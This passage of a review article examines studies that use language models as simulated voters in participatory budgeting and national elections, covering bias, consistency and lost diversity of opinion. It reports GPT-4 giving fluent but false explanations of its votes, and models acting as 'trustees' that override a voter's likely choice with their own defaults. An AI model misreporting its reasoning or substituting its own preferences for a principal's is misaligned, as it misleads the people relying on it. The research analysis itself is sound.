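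Reasoning didn't improve agreement with the students. GPT-4's average Jaccard similarity stayed the same (p = 0.99), and LLaMA-2's fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19 (p = 0.10). The collective results also changed little.

This is unsurprising, because the reasoning step added no information. The model had seen only the persona at that point, so it couldn't compare the projects, and it mostly restated the persona at greater length. The result is poor evidence about current reasoning models, which can work through the whole ballot before answering.

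Yang and colleagues think reasoning is more promising as a way to explain votes. Two of their published transcripts show why such explanations need checking. In the first, GPT-4 votes as the student from Nord who prefers transport. After listing its choices, it writes that four are in its home district and only the last is elsewhere.

| GPT-4's choice | Actual district |
|---|---|
| Safe Bike Paths around Irchel Park | Nord |
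| More Night Buses to Oerlikon | Nord |
| Free Bike Fixing Workshops | Süd |
| Bike Lanes on Seefeldstrasse | Ost |
| Car-free Langstrasse | West |

Only two of the five are in Nord. The explanation is fluent and fits the persona, and a reader without the project list would have no reason to doubt it.

In the second transcript, GPT-4 votes as a student from West with a strong preference for culture. Before seeing the list, it writes about galleries, theatres and music festivals. It then chooses five of the six projects in West. Only two of the five are cultural, and the others are bird houses, a wetland garden and a car-free street. At the end, GPT-4 still says its ballot strongly emphasises culture, although its choices match the student's district much better than the student's preference for culture.

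Two transcripts can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a plausible reason given by a model is weak evidence of how it arrived at its vote. A better test is to change one fact in the persona, such as the district, and see whether the vote changes.

### Groups that the totals hide

Qi and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B to simulate the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with profiles of nearly 11,000 survey respondents who had reported voting for one of the two main candidates. Each profile gave the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. It left out party identification. Including it would have made the task much easier.

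Both models matched between 80 and 86% of individual votes, but some of their errors recurred in the same groups. Claude underestimated the Democratic share in all three elections, by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points among men and by 4.7 to 10.8 points among people with no more than a high school education. Llama also underestimated it in both groups, by as much as 16.2 points. Claude is about three years newer than the Zurich models, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

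The errors for racial groups were less stable. The largest, for Native Americans in 2020, comes from a small sample, and in 2016 Claude had no statistically significant error for any racial group. Checking a model against one election therefore does not reliably predict which groups it will misrepresent in the next.

To find the cause, Qi and colleagues gave the models one fact at a time. When Claude received only a voter's gender, it gave one answer in all 20 runs for women and a different answer in all 20 runs for men, a gap of 100 points. That was 18 times the real gap, which implies that women in the sample were only about 5.5 points more Democratic than men. Adding the rest of the profile weakened the stereotype, but the simulated gap was still about 20 points, 3.6 times the real one.

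### Removing a fact from the profile

Leaving a fact out of a voter's profile may help if the model gives that fact too much weight. Qi and colleagues removed gender, education and race in turn from the 2020 profiles. The table shows the resulting errors, in percentage points, among the groups that the removed fact defines, such as men and women when gender was removed.

| Fact removed | Claude, largest error | Claude, average error | Llama, largest error | Llama, average error |
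|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Removing gender reduced the largest error for both models. Removing education greatly helped Claude but made no significant difference to Llama's group errors. Removing race increased the average error for both. The rise in Claude's largest racial error could be due to chance, because the estimate is imprecise. None of these changes significantly reduced the share of individual votes the models got right.

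Race predicts how Americans vote much better than gender does. Without race in the profile, Claude's predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the real figure to 18.5 points too low, because the other details couldn't make up for the missing information. Gender adds little once a voter's ideology is known, and Claude exaggerated its effect, so including it made the predictions less accurate overall.

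Removing personal details therefore does not always make a profile fairer. Whether a fact helps depends on how well it predicts people's actual votes and how much the model exaggerates its effect. The results for education show that this exaggeration can differ between models. Researchers need real votes to check whether a fact helps, but they may not have them for the people they most want to represent, such as those who abstain.

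Other remedies did worse. Repeating the question didn't help, so Qi and colleagues also told the model not to under-represent the voting preferences of the person's racial or ethnic community. In Claude's results for 2020, this instruction more than doubled the error among Native Americans, from 12.4 to 25.8 points, while individual accuracy barely changed.

The instruction may have failed because it implies that members of a racial group share a preference, which encourages the model to rely on race even more. It also did nothing to solve the larger and more consistent problem with gender. A version with instructions to consider individual and group factors separately harmed Claude's results less but didn't fix the errors either. With Llama, that version reduced some errors in 2012 and 2016, mainly by moving every group towards the Democrats in years when Llama's totals had been too Republican.

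### The moderate voters of Korea

A persona can also fail by omitting something that decides the vote. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) created 5,000 simulated South Korean voters from census records. Each had a political orientation based on survey data for people of similar age, sex, region and education. Kang adjusted the totals to match long-term polling, which made 48% of the voters moderates.

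In the first version, 97% of the moderates voted for progressive candidates. Moderates made up nearly half the electorate, so a conservative could not have won the simulated election, though one won the real presidency in 2022. The label "moderate" gave the model little information, and something other than the persona seems to have determined these votes.

Kang then rewrote the descriptions. The moderate was now described as an independent who had voted for both sides and judged candidates on their ability, economic record and scandals. Kang also told the model to compare both sides evenly and to answer as this voter, not as an AI.

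Kang compared the full system with a bare prompt that gave the voter's demographics and asked the model to pretend to be a Korean voter. On average over two models and five elections, the full system reduced the share of moderates voting progressive from 82% to 59%. It also cut the average error in vote shares from 36.8 to 7.1 percentage points. Much of the drop in error may have come from telling the model which voters were conservative, which the bare prompt apparently didn't do.

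The 59% is also hard to interpret, because the new persona practically tells the model to split the moderates evenly. A split near 50% then mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. Real moderates may swing heavily to one side in a particular year, and predicting that swing is the point of a forecast. The 59% is an average of results that range from 28 to 95%, depending on the model and election.

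The bias sometimes favored conservatives. With the bare prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B gave progressives only 2% of the moderate vote in 2024. For the 2025 presidential election, the full system overestimated the progressive candidate's share by 11.8 points with Qwen3 and the conservative's by 17.2 points with EXAONE-4.0-32B, a Korean model. The simulated ballot left out a third candidate who won 8.3%, which inflated the other shares, but this can't explain why the two models produced different winners from the same personas.

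The description of the election also mattered. In the 2017 race, Qwen3 gave the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9% of the vote, compared with his actual 21.4%. Kang moved Ahn to the top of the list, described his policies in as much detail as those of the two main candidates and presented the election as a three-way contest. His share rose to 18.8% with the same voters. Kang made these changes together, so the effect of list order alone is unknown. Kang also knew the real result when making them, whereas a forecaster wouldn't have known which candidate needed more attention.

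### When group differences are too small

The Korean models understated some differences between voters that Claude might have been expected to exaggerate. In the 2022 exit poll, support for the conservative candidate was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age, but the two best simulations produced a gap of only 6 to 7 points. Models across Kang's study also made regional strongholds look much less one-sided than they are.

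The regional error may have begun before any model voted. In the survey data, 56% of people in the progressive Jeolla region identified as progressive, but only 36% of the simulated voters there did after Kang's adjustment to create more moderates. The simulated region was less polarised than the real one, so the models' votes can't be the only cause of the error.

Other evidence does point to the models themselves. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of 14 small open models as they read descriptions of German voters. In most of the models, the spread of support across parties was similar for every group of voters, while in a real survey it differed considerably between groups. The study measured internal signals, not finished ballots, so it doesn't show directly how the models would vote. But researchers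 can't assume that a persona will always change a model's answers too much, or that one correction will suit every model and country.

### Voting for what is good for the voter

With all these personas, the model is asked to predict what a voter would choose. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking what would be good for the voter. The title's terms come from political theory, where a delegate votes as the people they represent would, and a trustee uses their own judgement of those people's interests.

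They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted for each person on ten contested policies, such as the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as childhood vaccination. As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote directly. As trustees, they scored how good a yes or no result would be for the person on a scale from 0 to 100, with separate scores for the short and long term. One version combined them as follows:

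$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

Here *α* is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes for whichever result has the higher *U*. In the paper's example, the voter is Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents, and the proposal is universal healthcare. Claude scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term.

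| Weight on the short term | Yes | No | Trustee's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58 | 70 | No |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 67 | 55 | Yes |

Acting as a delegate, Claude had predicted that Maria would vote no because of her politics. Maria is the same in every row of the table, so whoever sets *α* decides her vote.

Giving more weight to the long term also moved the votes towards each model's default, the answer it gave when asked about the policy without describing a voter. These defaults leaned liberal on the contested policies. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a long-term trustee. Agreement rose by far the most for Republican profiles, from 19% to 62% on average across the models, and fell slightly for Democratic profiles, from 92% to 86%.

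Trustee votes also moved closer to expert opinion on the five policies where experts agree, which Fulay and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But the models' defaults on those policies almost always matched the experts' view, so either better judgement or a stronger tendency towards the default could explain the change. Testing a policy where the model's default contradicts expert opinion would distinguish the two explanations.

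The voters in this study are imaginary, so nobody can check whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether the trustee votes would have served anyone's interests. The 19% for Republicans may be too low, if the models treated Republicans as agreeing with their party on everything. Part of the rise to 62% would then come from correcting that stereotype. A study with real people could ask them to vote first, then show them the trustee's choice and the reasons for it, and record how many would accept it as their own vote.

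## Replaying real elections with simulated voters

Researchers can replace the voters in a past election with simulated ones and compare the two results to see how often errors in individual ballots cancel out. Majumdar and colleagues did this for three American presidential elections and a participatory budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. In Aarau, the simulated ballots rarely matched those of the residents they represented, but the winning projects matched much more often, especially when a proportional rule selected them.

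Majumdar and colleagues published the final version of the study in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026. It covers six language models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-3-8B. Several are newer than those in the 2024 version, though none is a current flagship. As a benchmark, the researchers also trained a small neural network to predict votes from the same information about each voter.

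### What the 363 elections are

Majumdar and colleagues replayed the same few real votes in 363 simulations, each with a different combination of model, ballot format, voter description and aggregation rule. They counted each combination as one election, and in the abstract they refer to the total as 363 real-world elections.

| Source of the human votes | Options | People simulated | Simulated elections |
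|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | 17,010 | 21 |
| Aarau survey before the vote | 5 | 3,314 | 207 |
| Actual Aarau vote | 33 | 505 | 135 |

The Aarau survey gives 180 combinations of three ballot formats, four models (including the neural network), five kinds of voter description and three aggregation rules. Three more language models, each tested with a single kind of description, add 27. All 207 combinations use the same people and the same five hypothetical projects, so they are much weaker evidence than 207 separate elections would be.

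In the actual vote, 1,703 residents each distributed 10 points among at least three of the 33 projects competing for 50,000 francs. The researchers could simulate only the 505 voters who had also answered the survey. About 78% of these voters leaned left, so the results may not hold for a more conservative town.

The voter descriptions were more detailed than the Zurich personas. They included each voter's age, education and political views, the types of project they supported, and how much they wanted groups such as children or the elderly to benefit.

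### Comparing ballots pair by pair

Majumdar and colleagues turn every ballot into a list of preferences between pairs of projects. They record a preference when a voter gives one project more points than another, or approves one and not the other, and they leave out ties. The researchers then count how many of the person's preferences also appear on the simulated ballot.

| Project | Person's points | Model's points |
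|---|---|---|
| Bicycle pumps | 5 | 4 |
| Herb garden | 3 | 2 |
| Children's disco | 2 | 4 |
| Boule court | 0 | 0 |

In this invented example, the person's ballot contains six preferences. The model's ballot matches four of them: pumps over garden, and each of the other three projects over the boule court. It ties pumps with disco and reverses the order of garden and disco, so agreement is 4/6, or 67%. A less detailed ballot can make a model look more accurate. If the same two voters had cast approval ballots instead, both would have approved everything except the boule court, and agreement would be 100%.

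For collective agreement, the researchers apply the same method to the results. Every winning project counts as preferred to every losing one.

### How often the ballots matched

Individual agreement averaged 84.5% in the presidential elections, 28% in the Aarau survey and 5.7% in the actual Aarau vote. The fall looks like a collapse in accuracy as the number of options grows, but guessing also becomes harder. If a model approves *m* of *n* projects at random, its chance of matching any one of the person's preferences is

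$$\frac{m(n-m)}{n(n-1)}$$

For three of 33 projects, this is 90/1,056, or 8.5%. The paper doesn't give the exact denominator for its match rate, so the next table also shows the number of matches divided by all the preferences found on either ballot. The random ballots approve two projects in the survey and three in the actual vote.

| Vote | Reported agreement | Guessing, as a share of the person's preferences | Guessing, as a share of preferences on either ballot |
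|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau survey | 28% | 30% | 22% |
| Actual Aarau vote | 5.7% | 8.5% | 5% |

By either count, the 5.7% is close to what guessing would achieve, though these baselines are rough because the reported figures also include ballots with points or scores. There is some evidence that the models used the information they were given about voters, since agreement fell by 18.1% when the researchers left out the types of project a person supported. It fell by only 3.5% when they left out political interests. But a resident of Aarau could not have relied on any of these models to vote as they would.

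The 84.5% for presidential elections is better than the 50% that guessing would give. However, the descriptions stated whether the person was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, which makes most votes easy to predict. In the later study by Qi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well without that information.

GPT-4o Mini had the highest individual agreement of the six language models. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did no better than GPT-3.5. The neural network did slightly better than all six. If a city has enough real votes to train on, a simple statistical model may therefore predict the rest as well as a language model. A language model's advantage is that it can produce a ballot without earlier votes to learn from.

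Some voters were easier to represent than others. In Aarau, agreement was higher for people who wanted projects for families or the environment, and lower for those who wanted projects for the elderly. In the American data, agreement was higher for left-wing voters and lower for white voters. Majumdar and colleagues link these patterns to human cognitive biases, such as choosing what feels right emotionally. This explanation is speculative, because their method only shows which traits help predict agreement.

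### The same voter on different ballots

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether voters expressed the same preferences in each ballot format. People were consistent 97% of the time. Llama-3-8B was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 74%, GPT-3.5 72%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 71% and DeepSeek R1 69%.

The human figure overstates how consistently people vote across ballot formats. In the actual vote, residents filled in only the points ballot. The researchers derived the other two from it, taking the project with the most points as the single choice and every project with any points as approved, so the derived ballots will almost always agree with the original. Only the survey asked people to vote in each format, as the Zurich experiment also did. Most students in that experiment changed at least one choice.

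The models' figures are also hard to interpret. The researchers count a pair of projects as a match when both ballots show a preference and also when neither does. On a long ballot, neither does for most pairs. Two unrelated ballots that each approve three of 33 projects would match on 84% of pairs, and two that approve two of five would match on 58%. A score between 69 and 76% therefore doesn't show that a model had stable preferences.

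Llama-3-8B probably came first because, as Majumdar and colleagues note, it kept choosing from a small set of projects, which makes ballots similar in any format. A model that chose the same project for every voter would score even higher.

### How equal shares works

The aggregation rule strongly affected the collective result. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support.

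Suppose the budget is 100 and there are ten voters.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 50 | 6 voters |
| Sports hall | 50 | The same 6 voters |
| Library | 40 | The other 4 voters |

If the projects with the most votes win, the playground and the sports hall use up the whole budget, and four of the ten voters get nothing.

Under equal shares, each voter has 10 to spend. The six supporters of the playground have 60 between them and pay 8.33 each, which leaves them 10 in total, not enough for the sports hall. The other four voters have 40, exactly the cost of the library, so the rule funds the playground and the library. The playground and the sports hall are tied, so the city would need a tie-breaker to choose between them.

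Majumdar and colleagues also tested Phragmén's rule, another method designed to represent groups of voters in proportion to their size. Collective agreement between people and models averaged 69.9% under these two rules, 31.6% higher than when the most popular projects won.

### Why the proportional results were more stable

Under equal shares, a project needs enough supporters to pay for it, so a cheap project needs very few. With 1,703 voters and 50,000 francs, each Aarau voter had about 29 francs. The public herb garden cost 800 francs, so 28 supporters could have paid for it. The water playground cost 25,000 francs and needed at least 852 supporters, half of all voters. If a few hundred people support the herb garden, it will still win even if a model gets many of their ballots wrong. When the most popular projects win instead, a project near the cut-off can lose its place if a competitor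 gains a few votes.

The ten-voter example above shows that this stability depends on a project having more supporters than it needs to be funded. If a model mistakes one of the six for a library supporter, equal shares still funds the playground and the library, while the vote totals become a three-way tie. But if it mistakes one of the four library supporters for a supporter of the playground and sports hall, the remaining three have only 30 between them, which is too little to fund the library, while the result by vote totals stays the same.

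The human votes from Aarau also show how stable the rule is. Majumdar and colleagues removed random groups of voters and counted how many projects, on average, entered or left the list of winners.

| Voters removed | Changes under equal shares | Changes when the most popular projects win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 85% | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The researchers caution that equal shares elects many more projects, which makes its results look more alike. For example, two random sets of seven winners from 33 projects would agree on 17% of the winner-over-loser pairs, and two random sets of 16 winners would agree on 26%. To control for this, they kept only the most popular equal-shares winners, matching the number the other rule elects. The advantage of equal shares then fell from 31.6% to 22.8%.

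This control may still favour equal shares because it drops that rule's least popular winners, which are probably the most likely to change, while the other rule keeps all of its marginal winners.

Another reason not to credit the models with the whole 69.9% is that the voting rule would produce some agreement even with random ballots. If all 505 simulated voters had approved three projects at random, each project would have had about 46 supporters, with about 4,500 francs between them. At least 19 of the 33 projects cost 4,000 francs or less. Voters would have had to divide their money between projects, but random ballots would still have funded many of the cheap ones, including some that real voters also chose. Running random ballots through the same rule would show how much of the agreement comes from the rule. If random ballots also produced close to 70% agreement, the models' high collective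 agreement would be weak evidence of how well they represent people.

### When errors cancel

Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters prefer A and 480 prefer B, and 200 of them let a model vote for them. These 200 are typical of the electorate, with 104 preferring A and 96 preferring B, so the other 800 vote 416 to 384 for A.

| How the model votes for the 200 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| As they would have voted | 520 | 480 |
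| At random | 516 | 484 |
| For B 70% of the time | 476 | 524 |
| 160 correct votes, 20 errors in each direction | 520 | 480 |
| 160 correct votes, 40 errors that all favour B | 480 | 520 |

A model that votes at random leaves the winner unchanged on average, although B would win by chance about 1% of the time. A model with a steady lean towards B changes the winner once it picks B more than 58% of the time. The models in the last two rows have the same individual agreement of 80% but elect different winners.

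Random votes are harmless only if the people who delegate are typical of all voters. Suppose 130 of the 200 who delegate prefer A and 70 prefer B, while the other 800 vote 390 for A and 410 for B. A would win 520 to 480 if everyone voted. If a model votes at random for the 200 and splits their votes evenly, B wins 510 to 490, even though the model has no preference for B. This case is realistic because the people most likely to need a representative may well differ from those who vote.

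The American results show errors in the totals. The next table gives the lead, in percentage points, of the candidate who was ahead among the survey respondents.

| Election | Respondents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

Both models produced the same winner as the respondents every time, but the size of the winner's lead was off by 4 to 12 points. Equal error rates among both candidates' supporters would shrink a lead, because the leader has more votes to lose. With 15.5% of votes wrong on each side, a lead of 16 points becomes about 11. This could explain GPT-3.5's lead in 2020. It can't explain why the models' leads were too large in 2012 and 2016, so their errors must have favoured the leader. GPT-4o Mini understated the lead in 2020, and a correction based on the earlier elections would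 have made that error worse.

Combining a model's repeated answers differently would not remove this kind of error. Qi and colleagues found errors concentrated among men and less educated voters. They tried counting each voter's share of Democratic answers over five runs instead of the majority answer. No group's error changed by more than 1.5 points, because a model that was wrong about a voter was usually wrong in most runs.

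### Standing in for people who might not vote

Majumdar and colleagues wanted to know whether simulated voters could repair a result distorted by low turnout. They identified Aarau voters with low engagement, low digital literacy or low trust in institutions, removed them from the vote and then replaced them with AI representatives. They measured how much of the lost agreement with the full result came back:

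$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{AI}} - c_{\text{absent}}}{1 - c_{\text{absent}}}$$

Here *c* is the agreement with the full-turnout result, either when AI representatives vote in the group's place or when the group is absent. If agreement falls to 80% without the group and the representatives raise it to 90%, they recover half of the loss.

The test covered the 252 voters with the necessary data, 126 of whom were classed as having low engagement. When GPT-3.5 voted for 94 of those 126 under equal shares, recovery was up to 50% higher than when it voted for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with low digital literacy and 25% for those with low trust. AI representation worked no better for the most active voters than for randomly chosen ones.

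These percentages describe small changes in a single vote. The extra recovery came from an average of 0.7 more projects under equal shares and 0.5 more when the most popular projects won. The benefits also varied across the 17 of Aarau's 18 districts for which the paper gives results. Recovery was lower than for the same number of random voters in seven of these districts when the most popular projects won, and in two under equal shares.

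The test also included only people who had voted. They resemble frequent abstainers, but they cared enough to take part and answer two surveys. People who abstain may have different preferences, and they leave no ballot to check a model's prediction against. A better test would recruit people who had abstained and ask them, before they learned the result, how they would have voted.

In the Aarau survey, removing the likely abstainers didn't change the winners under equal shares, so AI representatives were unnecessary. That suggests a city worried about low turnout could start by changing its aggregation rule, which doesn't require casting votes on anyone's behalf.

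### Policy choices in Brazil

Gudiño and colleagues tested whether an absent voter's representative would do better if it could learn from real choices. They used data from 267 Brazilians who took part in an online experiment during the 2022 presidential election. Participants saw two policy proposals at a time, from a list of 67, and picked the one they preferred, making 8,719 choices in total.

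The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants, along with each person's age, sex, education, location and political views. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from the same personal details. LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gudiño and colleagues tested whether the models had learned more than party loyalty by comparing them with the simple rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction, the models were right 65 to 77% of the time.

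A stricter test would compare the models with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal. A model could learn from the first half of the participants that nearly everyone likes a certain proposal, then predict it for the second half without knowing anything about them. One result suggests this happened to some extent. When the researchers used the models to estimate the overall ranking of proposals, the choice of which personal details to include made little difference.

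The models helped most with that ranking. Real choices from only 5% of the participants, or about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in how often each proposal won. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. When the real choices came from a quarter of the participants, the gain shrank to between 7 and 10 percentage points. Simulated votes are therefore most useful when there are few real votes, which is also when there is the least data to check them against.

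All six models predicted individual choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives, and for college graduates than for people without a degree. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group for this test, so the imbalance in the original sample can't explain these gaps.

Gudiño and colleagues also asked every question twice, swapping the order of the proposals. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally gave the same answer more than 70% of the time. The other models often fell below that, although they were about as accurate. All the models had seen both orders in training. Without any training, they always chose the first proposal.

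When swapping the options changes a model's answer, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those questions is exactly 50%. If a model is right 70% of the time over both orders and consistent on 70% of questions, its accuracy on the consistent ones is (0.70 − 0.15)/0.70, or about 79%. Researchers can therefore swap the order to find which answers deserve more trust, even when they don't know how the person would vote. The models in this study are old, but the same check works with any newer one.

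### Whether to let a model vote for someone

Majumdar and colleagues argue for using AI to represent people who want to vote but would otherwise be kept from it by barriers such as poor digital skills. Turnout in participatory budgeting is usually very low, and the people who don't vote are not a random sample. The researchers say they do not advocate replacing human voters, and they exclude anyone who abstains on purpose. They think AI representation should be a temporary measure that helps bring people back to voting until it is no longer needed.

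These groups are hard to tell apart. Someone who distrusts the city government may have abstained for that reason, and would be unlikely to want software chosen by the city to vote in their name. Asking for consent would solve this, but the people who are hardest to reach would also be the least likely to reply.

Gudiño and colleagues' broader aim is to give each citizen control of a digital twin that could vote on every policy separately. In an election, citizens choose between packages of policies, so someone who agrees with one party on health and another on taxes can't express both views. The researchers conclude that language models are not ready for this role because option order affects their choices, their accuracy is uneven, their training data is secret, and there is no good explanation for why a model picks one proposal over another.

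Gudiño-Rosero, that study's first author, was more cautious in a 2026 thesis. Citizens who trust their twins might stop learning about the issues, and a government could monitor or manipulate people using the detailed political profiles that twins need. Gudiño-Rosero argued against handing political decisions to autonomous AI and suggested building twins of elected politicians from public records instead. In an experiment with simulated Swiss lawmakers, the agents were given each lawmaker's real vote and wrote statements to explain positions. Gudiño-Rosero thought it unrealistic that a lawmaker would let an agent vote alone on national issues.

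Because of the inconsistencies and lack of variety they found in Zurich, Yang and colleagues would use models only to assist human voters. A model could explain choices or point out costs, but the person would still cast the vote. A bias such as GPT-4's preference for cycling projects might still affect its advice and influence voters, though those who disagreed could ignore it.

None of these researchers wants to replace people who are willing to vote. They disagree about whether an unreliable simulated vote is better than no vote, and the answer depends on the vote's purpose. If the aim is a result that reflects the whole population, simulated votes could help even if most of them are wrong, provided the errors cancel out. But a city could pursue the same aim by giving more weight to votes from under-represented groups, as pollsters do, without casting votes on anyone's behalf.

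A twin that votes for an absent person needs to agree with that particular person, and the Aarau ballots fall far short of this. A twin could cast fewer wrong votes by voting only when it gives the same answer in both option orders and asking its owner about the rest. With the less consistent Brazilian models, it would have to ask about more than 30% of the choices. It could still be wrong on the others, so its owner would also need a chance to review those votes before they were counted.

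## Comparing the spread of simulated and human opinion

A simulated electorate can pick the right winners and still misrepresent how much the voters disagree. The Zurich ballots gave some evidence of this, since the number of projects approved varied less among GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 ballots than among the students' ballots. Later studies with newer models mostly found that simulated opinion is much narrower than real opinion, but one found that two language models kept more variety than a standard statistical method. These findings may differ because an electorate can lose diversity in several ways.

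### Three kinds of lost diversity

In the simplest case, simulated voters agree too much on a single question, as when 95 of 100 simulated residents support bike lanes but only 60 of 100 real residents do. They may also give too few distinct combinations of answers across questions, or reduce groups to stereotypes, so that everyone of the same age or party answers alike.

The totals don't show the last two losses. Suppose ten people and ten simulated voters each vote yes or no on bike lanes and on a festival.

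| Answers | People | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 3 | 5 |
| Lanes only | 2 | 0 |
| Festival only | 2 | 0 |
| No to both | 3 | 5 |

Each project gets five votes from the people and five from the simulated voters, so the vote totals are the same. But the people give four different combinations of answers, while the simulated voters give two.

Now suppose half of the voters in each electorate are under 40. Among the human voters, three of the five younger ones and two of the five older ones want bike lanes. Among the simulated voters, all the younger ones and none of the older ones want them. Age explains 4% of the variance in the human votes on lanes and 100% of it in the simulated votes.

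Missing combinations can change which projects a city funds. Suppose both projects cost 30 and the city uses equal shares, which gives each voter 10 from a budget of 100. If the lanes are funded first, their five supporters pay 6 each. Among the people, three of the festival's five supporters also paid for the lanes and have 4 left, while the other two have 10. Together they have 32, so the festival is funded. Among the simulated voters, all five paid for the lanes and have 4 left, so they have only 20 together and the festival is not funded.

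### A map of policy preferences

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested whether language models' simulated choices between pairs of policy proposals are less diverse than people's. On online platforms, 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil made 20 choices each. The researchers told a model each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, then asked which of the same two proposals that person would choose. Nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families answered for the Chileans, and three of them also answered for the French and Brazilians.

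Most people saw different pairs of proposals, so their answers can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore turned the choices into a map:

1. Every person and every proposal gets a point in a square.
2. A small neural network predicts each choice from the gaps between the person's point and those of the two proposals. Training moves the points and adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible.
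3. The researchers make one map from the people's choices and another from the simulated choices.
4. They rotate, resize and shift the simulated map until its proposals lie as close as possible to the same proposals on the human map. The simulated voters move with them.

The measure of diversity is the total variance of the voters' positions on the map.

| Country | Proposals | Variance of simulated voters, as a share of people's |
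|---|---|---|
| Chile | 90 | 0.4–6.2% |
| France | 120 | 8.6–10.5% |
| Brazil | 67 | 2.5–4.3% |

The result did not depend on where the points started. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia refitted the maps from 30 random starting points for three models in each country, and the simulated variance was lower than the human variance in all 270 comparisons.

The models also matched individuals poorly, agreeing with between 51 and 57% of the Chileans' choices when random guessing would match half. On each person's last two choices, a rule that picked the more popular proposal was right 68% of the time, while the three main models scored between 53 and 61%. The rule's measure of popularity came from real choices that the models were not given, but the rule used no information about the individual.

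Swapping the two proposals changed 12.3 to 31.2% of the models' choices. Telling the models where a Chilean stood politically made them 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points less accurate.

### Naming the ends of the left-right scale

The prompts gave political position as a bare number, such as 3 out of 10, without saying which end was the left. In a follow-up test with Qwen3-32B, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right". The labels changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of the choices.

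They then calculated how much more the right favoured each proposal than the left did, and correlated these gaps with those among real people. The table gives the results for the original order of the proposals.

| Country | Correlation, number only | Correlation, ends labelled | Variance, number only | Variance, ends labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.44 | 0.41 | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| France | 0.49 | 0.83 | 10.3% | 28.1% |
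| Brazil | 0.41 | 0.77 | 3.1% | 18.5% |

Without the labels, the simulated Chilean left and right were often on the wrong sides. The labels made the pattern of political divisions more realistic in all three countries but raised agreement with individuals by only 3.1 to 4.2 points. With the labels, the divisions were too large, at about 2.7 times their real size in Chile and 1.1 to 1.6 times in France and Brazil, where they had been too small without the labels.

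The higher variance in France and Brazil probably comes from option order rather than a real improvement. In both countries, the published data list the person's chosen proposal first in every pair, so a model that leans towards the first option will match some of each person's real choices, including unusual ones. The paper's figures imply that Qwen3-32B chose the first option for French voters 57% of the time without labels and 66% with them. When the proposals were reversed, the variance with labels was only 8.7% in France and 3.2% in Brazil.

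### How to read the map's percentages

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed the results in Chile. Average variance rose from 2.8% to 3.1% of the human variance, and agreement stayed at 54%. The models answered each question only once at each temperature, so this small increase could be noise rather than differences between voters.

Some loss of variation is unavoidable because the personas are so short. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position, and 87% of them had the same combination as someone else. At a temperature of 0, a model should give two people with the same persona the same answer to the same question, even if they disagree. The researchers turned reasoning off and tested no commercial models, so a current reasoning model with fuller personas might do better.

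Resizing the map creates a further problem, which the following calculation, this reference's own, illustrates. When two sets of proposals have little in common, the closest fit comes from shrinking the simulated map towards its centre. The simulated voters shrink too:

$$\text{measured share} = \rho^2 \times \frac{V_s/P_s}{V_h/P_h}$$

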